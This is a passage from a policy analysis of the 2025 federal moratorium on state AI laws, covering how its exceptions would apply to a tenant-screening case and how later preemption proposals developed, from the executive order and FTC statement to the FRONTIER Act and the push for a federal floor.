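The drafters probably meant something in between, that a law had to either ease the use of AI or treat AI like other technology, and that any fee had to be fair in both cases. That reading makes sense, but a court would have had to rearrange the sentence to adopt it.

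Brody overstated one part of this argument when he wrote that it seemed practically impossible to meet the purpose and equal-treatment conditions together, so that the moratorium would block even state subsidies for technology. A law that only repeals a permit requirement for AI tools meets all three conditions, and so does a grant with no new rules attached. This helps the groups, because a judge could have read the "and" literally and still given the exception a coherent purpose, which is to protect laws that promote AI without adding requirements.

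### A tenant-screening score under both readings

Suppose a landlord rejects a Black applicant because a screening company's software gave the applicant a low score. The state sues the landlord under its fair-housing law. That law is decades old and does not mention software, but it forbids practices that exclude more tenants of one race than another without a good reason.

The software is an automated decision system because the definition includes scores and the landlord relied on one. If the company sells its scores nationally, the system has also entered interstate commerce.

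On Brody and Venzke's reading, the lawsuit would control how the landlord may use the score, so the fair-housing law regulates the system. The law's purpose is not to ease the use of AI, so it cannot meet all three conditions, and the state would lose. The state could still sue a landlord who rejected the same applicant using a paper checklist.

On the supporters' reading, the law regulates housing and affects the score only because the landlord chose to use one. Even if a court disagreed, the law is general and applies to every method of screening. Landlords could rank applicants with checklists before they had software, so a comparable system exists, Brookman's objection is weak, and the case goes ahead. The state would have a harder time if it sued the screening company and asked the court to order a new version of the score, because that looks much more like a design requirement on the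 system itself.

The federal Fair Housing Act would apply on either reading, because the moratorium covered only state and local law. The applicant would lose any extra protection the state law gave. Brody notes that state civil-rights laws are on average more protective than federal ones.

Now suppose the state also has a newer law requiring landlords who use automated scores to test them for bias and tell applicants about them. This law names automated decision systems and gives their users duties that a landlord with a paper checklist does not have, so it fails the equal-treatment condition. The state could not enforce it on either reading.

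Frazier and Thierer seem to have missed this when they advised states on how to draft laws the moratorium would allow. They suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its antidiscrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" used by lenders. But the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so it would have banned such a law. In the comments that Hendrix collected, Thierer had even praised the moratorium for limiting "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on automated decision-making. If the moratorium's own supporters could misjudge which laws it allowed, state legislatures would have struggled to tell too.

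### Did the Senate fix the wording?

The Senate's drafts solved some of these problems and created others. The June 5 text, reproduced in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), no longer required general laws to pass the "comparable functions" test. A requirement only had to come from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" (common law is the rules that judges develop case by case). This answered Brookman's objection, but the draft kept the "and" and dropped the exception for criminal provisions.

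| Version | What a general law had to show | How the conditions fit together | Exception for criminal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee | Same treatment of non-AI systems with comparable functions | Four conditions joined by "and" | None |
| House-passed | Same treatment of non-AI systems with comparable functions | Three conditions joined by "and" | Yes |
| Senate, June 5 | That it was generally applicable | Three conditions joined by "and" | None |
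| Cruz-Blackburn | That it was generally applicable and put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | Probably purpose or general law, plus fair fees | Apparently none |

Cruz's committee said in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that a later draft "makes clear" that the program would not affect a state's tech-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection. Cruz clearly wanted the text to do this, but the structural problem seems to have lasted until the compromise with Blackburn at the end of June.

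The best outside analysis of that compromise comes from *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Arnold and Bullock found that the compromise slightly rearranged the paragraphs, probably to make the fee condition apply both to laws that promote AI and to general laws. Under that structure, a civil-rights law would no longer have needed the purpose of easing the use of AI to stay in force. Arnold and Bullock also described the earlier Senate text as exempting generally applicable laws, so they do not seem to have accepted the strictest reading of "and" even before the change.

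### The "undue or disproportionate burden" test

The compromise named more kinds of exempt law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the list, which includes laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the same clause described these as laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law of a listed kind could therefore lose its exemption if it burdened AI too heavily.

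Many of the groups thought this was worse than what it replaced. The coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) that wrote to the Senate on June 30 said states had passed many of the listed laws in response to new problems caused by algorithms and AI. Such laws "burden AI systems by design", it argued, so the test would remove the laws that the list appeared to protect. EPIC's objection about the ELVIS Act used the same reasoning. Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) objected that the senators were putting AI systems ahead of people.

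Arnold and Bullock largely agreed with the groups. They thought the test most likely applied to everything on the list, partly because a comma separated the test from the final item, common law. Cantwell's quotation of the clause has no such comma. Their other reason was that common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI disproportionately, so a test that applied only to common law would have had little point. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably not have been saved. They also warned that some general laws, such as those on data protection, might lose an exemption the previous draft had given them.

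In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, R Street replied that the new language only clarified an existing exemption. It expected states to stretch the phrase "generally applicable" to pass laws that regulated AI without naming it. That might have happened, but it does not explain why the drafters added a burden test after the list, since they did not need one to confirm that general laws were exempt.

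The groups were right that the test made things worse for laws that fall mainly on AI, including child-safety and likeness laws, but it is less clear that it did so for ordinary civil-rights law. A fair-housing law puts much the same burden on a landlord who uses a checklist as on one who uses software, and the new structure probably removed the "and" problem for such a law. In *The Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “NO” on Cruz-Blackburn Amendment 2602*, Montoya-Boyer nevertheless told senators that the compromise would prevent the enforcement of state civil-rights laws. The list did not mention those laws, which was a fair reason to worry, but it only gave examples, so leaving them out did not exclude them.

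Some of the other objections were also too strong. The June 30 coalition said states would have to prove that their laws met the test, but the quoted clause does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. Public Citizen said the test undermined "every consumer protection law passed at the state level", which cannot be right for laws that apply equally to people and software. Cantwell's example of robocalls was more specific. Several states, including Arkansas since 1981, restrict automatic dialing machines but not human callers, so their laws do treat automated systems differently. But a machine working through a list of phone numbers probably does not use AI or make the kind of decision the bill described.

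### Which claims the wording supports

The groups' strongest claim was a modest one, the Leadership Conference's warning that the moratorium "could also frustrate enforcement" of general laws. The moratorium's text supports this claim. Even much later, Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means for AI and no case law that did much to clarify it.

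That uncertainty would have done harm even if states had eventually won. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an earlier commentary on the Senate's broadband version, thought that private companies could probably enforce the ban themselves, as courts had allowed under a similarly worded airline law. According to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a company that expected a state to sue could ask a federal court to declare the state law unenforceable, or wait for the lawsuit and raise the moratorium as a defense. The screening company would have had a strong reason to try. Brody expected the courts to take at least five to ten years to settle the scope of the ban, which is at least half of its planned ten-year term.

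Brody's conclusion that a block on all state civil law involving computers was "the only reasonable interpretation" is much harder to defend. A court would have to adopt the broadest meaning of "regulating", the broadest meaning of the definitions and the strictest meaning of "and" in the same case. The Leadership Conference's statement that the ban covered "any computerized system" has the same weakness. The more alarming examples also make this outcome less likely, because a judge who saw that a reading led to such results would look hard for another. *Ten Years of Total Immunity* warns, for example, that a person could direct a self-driving car to do 90 miles per hour through a school zone and be immune from state speeding laws.

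The phrase "total immunity", which Demand Progress and its co-signatories also used in May, was wrong on any reading. Federal civil-rights and consumer law would have continued to apply to AI companies, and the House text spared state criminal provisions. The phrase was somewhat closer to the truth when the May letter went out, because the committee text at that time did not yet have the criminal exception. It would have been defensible to say that AI companies might be immune from state civil law for harm done through AI.

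Chilson was also wrong to say "completely unaffected". Frazier and Thierer, who were on the same side, accepted that the moratorium could restrict AI-specific provisions in privacy laws, and that the terms "regulating" and "comparable functions" could both lead to litigation.

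## What federal law would the groups accept, and how have they answered later attempts to override state laws?

Clearer drafting would not have ended the argument, because the two sides also disagreed about whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI before it had passed its own rules. The groups have since fought several more attempts to override state laws. Many of them now want floor preemption, a federal minimum standard that leaves stronger state laws in force.

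### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies cannot easily follow different AI rules in every state. The R Street Institute's guide cites two bills then pending in New York and Illinois that would each have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. Frazier and Thierer thought such costs would add up quickly, especially for small labs and startups. President Trump later made the same point more crudely, saying that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you can forget it," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). But the laws the groups were defending mostly require notices, tests or labels, not approvals.

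R Street counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. But most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even so, 131 new laws in a year are a lot for a company without a legal department to review.

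CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and Congress can learn very little from it about what state laws cost a small firm.

The groups answered that most state AI laws are narrow and that Congress was offering nothing in their place. Consumer Reports pointed to a California law that helps people recognize AI-made content and to Tennessee's protection for performers' voices. Grace Gedye, its AI policy analyst, found it unusual for Congress to block state protections "especially without offering meaningful alternatives." Colorado's 2024 Act was much broader, but most of the 16 laws Haykel reviewed deal with a single practice or kind of product.

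Frazier and Thierer replied that Congress had limited state rules before without replacing them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state requirements that kept companies from offering telecommunications services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. They also cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which took away states' power over airlines' rates, routes and services.

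These precedents are weaker than they look. Barring states from taxing internet access removes no safeguard. Telephone companies still answered to the Federal Communications Commission after 1996, and airlines still answer to a federal safety regulator, but AI had no comparable regulator in 2025. Frazier and Thierer expected existing consumer-protection, civil-rights and product-liability law to fill the gap, but those laws rarely require a company to test a system before using it or to tell people that it has done so.

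### Would sparing enacted laws have been enough?

The groups would probably not have accepted a compromise that let states keep their existing AI laws and blocked only new ones. In its first statement on the House bill, in May 2025, Consumer Reports objected to blocking both existing state laws and future protections. Gedye listed issues that states might want to address, including market manipulation, threats to critical infrastructure and the treatment of AI whistleblowers, which few state AI laws then covered. The child-safety coalition had even more to lose from a freeze on new laws, since its letters were largely about pending chatbot bills.

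Later events support the groups on this point. Since the Senate vote, California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models. A compromise that protected only laws already enacted in July 2025 would have blocked all three.

The groups were less united on whether any preemption could be acceptable. On July 23, 2025, after reports that the administration's AI Action Plan would include preemption, Demand Progress and its co-signers wrote to Trump that they were "united in opposition" to preemption of state AI laws and that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium." The co-signers included EPIC, Encode AI, The Leadership Conference and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy.

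Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Consumer Reports did not sign the July letter, although ARI had signed the May letter. In a paper for ARI, Haykel had seen some merit in a single national rule, and the group has since judged federal proposals by how much state law they displace and what they offer in exchange.

Even the groups that rejected all preemption wanted federal law. The July letter asked for "meaningful federal protections" alongside state ones. That December, EPIC's deputy director likewise argued that Congress could set a national standard "without taking away state authority" (quoted in EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation*). A federal floor is close to that position because, although it displaces weaker state laws, it gives residents of those states more protection.

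### The defense bill and the executive order

The next attempt came in November 2025, when Republicans considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. More than 250 organizations wrote to congressional leaders and the heads of the armed services committees on November 19. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) reuses most of the earlier letters' text, including the weak citation on health care. The list of signatories changed more than the text did, adding local campaigns against data centers, such as No Landover Data Center, and many more parents' groups. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) also blames AI chatbots for contributing to several teenagers' suicides, a charge that had become more prominent since the spring.

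Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) attributes Congress's resistance to bipartisan criticism and pushback from some governors, so it is hard to tell how much the letter mattered.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, he directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to sue states over their AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration found "onerous" would also lose access to BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks, a return to the broadband condition of June 2025.

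EPIC argued that a president cannot override state AI laws alone. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's *Trump signs executive order on ‘national framework’ for AI regulation* (2025) quotes its litigation director, John Davisson, who noted that Trump's order did not "identify any legal authority" for preempting those laws. EPIC was right that the order left every state law in force. But the order could still pressure states, because a president can send federal lawyers to court and an agency can withhold grants.

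### The White House framework and the FTC

The order also directed officials to recommend that Congress adopt a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws (DLA Piper, 2026). The White House published their proposal on March 20, 2026, and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

In EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), Butler called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." EPIC noted that the framework changed no law by itself. The framework promised to spare generally applicable consumer-protection laws and laws protecting children, but EPIC objected that it made no such promise for state privacy laws or laws written in response to AI. The groups had worried about the same gap in 2025.

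The Consumer Federation of America (2026) distrusted even the exemption for children. It cited leaked accounts of David Sacks, a White House adviser, calling lawmakers in Utah and Florida to try to stop AI bills on child safety. If accurate, those accounts are a good reason to read a bill's text before relying on the White House's description of it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, made the third attempt. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that the executive order had requested. The theory is roughly that if a state's antidiscrimination law leads a company to adjust a model that ranks job applicants accurately, the new ranking is less accurate, and the company deceives its customers if it presents that ranking as accurate. Under the proposed statement, federal law would therefore override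 a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. This would be implied preemption, in which federal law overrides state law even though Congress has never said that it does.

In its July 31 comments, EPIC (2026) urged the FTC to abandon its policy statement and denied that the agency had authority to preempt state law. EPIC also argued that the FTC had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law. The denial of authority was a little too broad, since a binding federal regulation can sometimes displace a conflicting state law. However, a policy statement is not binding and only announces how an agency reads the law.

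Others outside the coalition had similar doubts. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research center, told the FTC that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act." A group of State Attorneys General (2026) rejected the premise that a model's original outputs are neutral and reliable. That objection challenges the core of the theory, because correcting a ranking that was already biased does not make it less truthful. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) adds that the FTC barely argued for implied preemption. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

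### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on these arguments. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both challenged the act. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 without deciding the suits, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

The new law relies mainly on notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC said the law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" that the 2024 Act had contained. A rejected tenant, for example, may learn that software scored the application but will usually have no way to tell whether the score was biased.

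Colorado faced other pressure besides the lawsuits. R Street Institute had listed Governor Polis, a Democrat, among the supporters of the federal moratorium in 2025, so he already had doubts about state AI rules. Still, the episode shows a limit of EPIC's legal argument, because a state can lose much of a law without any court deciding that federal law overrides it.

In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment," but Lamont signed it.

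### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Congress now has a proposal that, unlike the moratorium, contains federal rules. It began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

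The sponsors narrowed it and introduced the result in July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the rules. Most of these provisions would have little effect on small firms, which feature prominently in the case for the moratorium.

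Under Section 9(b), states could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on companies that develop AI. The ban covers three areas:

- public disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification concerning those risks
- incident reporting to government

Four savings clauses protect other state powers. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, although courts have not yet settled what "generally applicable" means for AI. They could regulate those who use or deploy AI, including through civil-rights, consumer and privacy law, as long as they placed no duties on developers about how to build, test or release a model. They could also protect minors from AI and set rules for their own agencies. A law would need to satisfy only one of these clauses, whereas the 2025 text arguably required it to satisfy every condition.

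Nearly all the laws the groups defended in 2025 would survive. Illinois employers would still have to tell workers about AI in hiring, New York City could still require bias audits, and Tennessee could keep its law on voices, because none of these laws concerns catastrophic risk.

The incident-reporting area is drafted more loosely. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they are linked to catastrophic risk, and Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small medical chatbot to report dangerous failures, even though the federal rules would not apply to that developer. The heading's reference to "frontier AI" would help the state argue for a narrower reading.

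### Does it reach laws already in force?

The text leaves unclear whether Section 9(b) would block state laws already enacted. States could not "adopt or enforce" the barred requirements, which suggests that it would. But the ban applies only to "new" obligations, a word the bill does not define. A state could argue that a duty already in its law when Congress acts is not new.

The sponsors seem to have intended the broader reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at state frontier-safety statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Frazier and Thierer had used the RAISE Act as a warning in 2025, when it was still a bill.

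If the clause does reach those laws, there could be a gap in protection, because Section 9 has no delayed start and large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. In the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the bill but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Section 9's preemption is narrower than the June draft's but would last longer, because it has no expiry date.

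The revision divided the groups that had been "united in opposition" a year earlier. Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)," according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was a step in the right direction but still had some important issues to fix. These endorsements come from a sponsor's press releases, which favor praise. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is less favorable, as its title shows.

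### A federal floor

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about what a federal AI law should contain. ARI (2026) published the letter, which Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Encode and Common Sense Media also signed. The signers asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and "a strong floor" that would leave states free to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

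Demand Progress Action also signed, so the floor had support from organizers of the no-preemption letters as well as from groups that had been more open to a national rule. EPIC and The Leadership Conference did not sign. The letter was about catastrophic risk, and a floor for frontier models would do nothing about biased hiring software or tenant screening, so the savings clauses matter more to civil-rights groups.

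Trahan moved to the same position on November 19. A new summary of the bill replaces the ban in Section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal rules would stand.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal AI rules in return | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (2025) | Most laws specific to AI | None | Ten years |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on AI development | Frontier safety rules | Three years |
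| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Developers' duties in three areas | Frontier safety rules | No end date |
| Trahan's November revision | Weaker laws only | Frontier safety rules | Full text not released by November 29 |

Congress therefore has to choose between a single national rule for frontier developers and a minimum that states may exceed. The industry has less reason to want a minimum, because California and New York could keep their own requirements and companies would still have to follow them. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, had welcomed the July version as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork," according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

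A floor would also need a way to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting the same incident, but harder when it demands faster reports and lets developers withhold more from the public. A company could take that question to court. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
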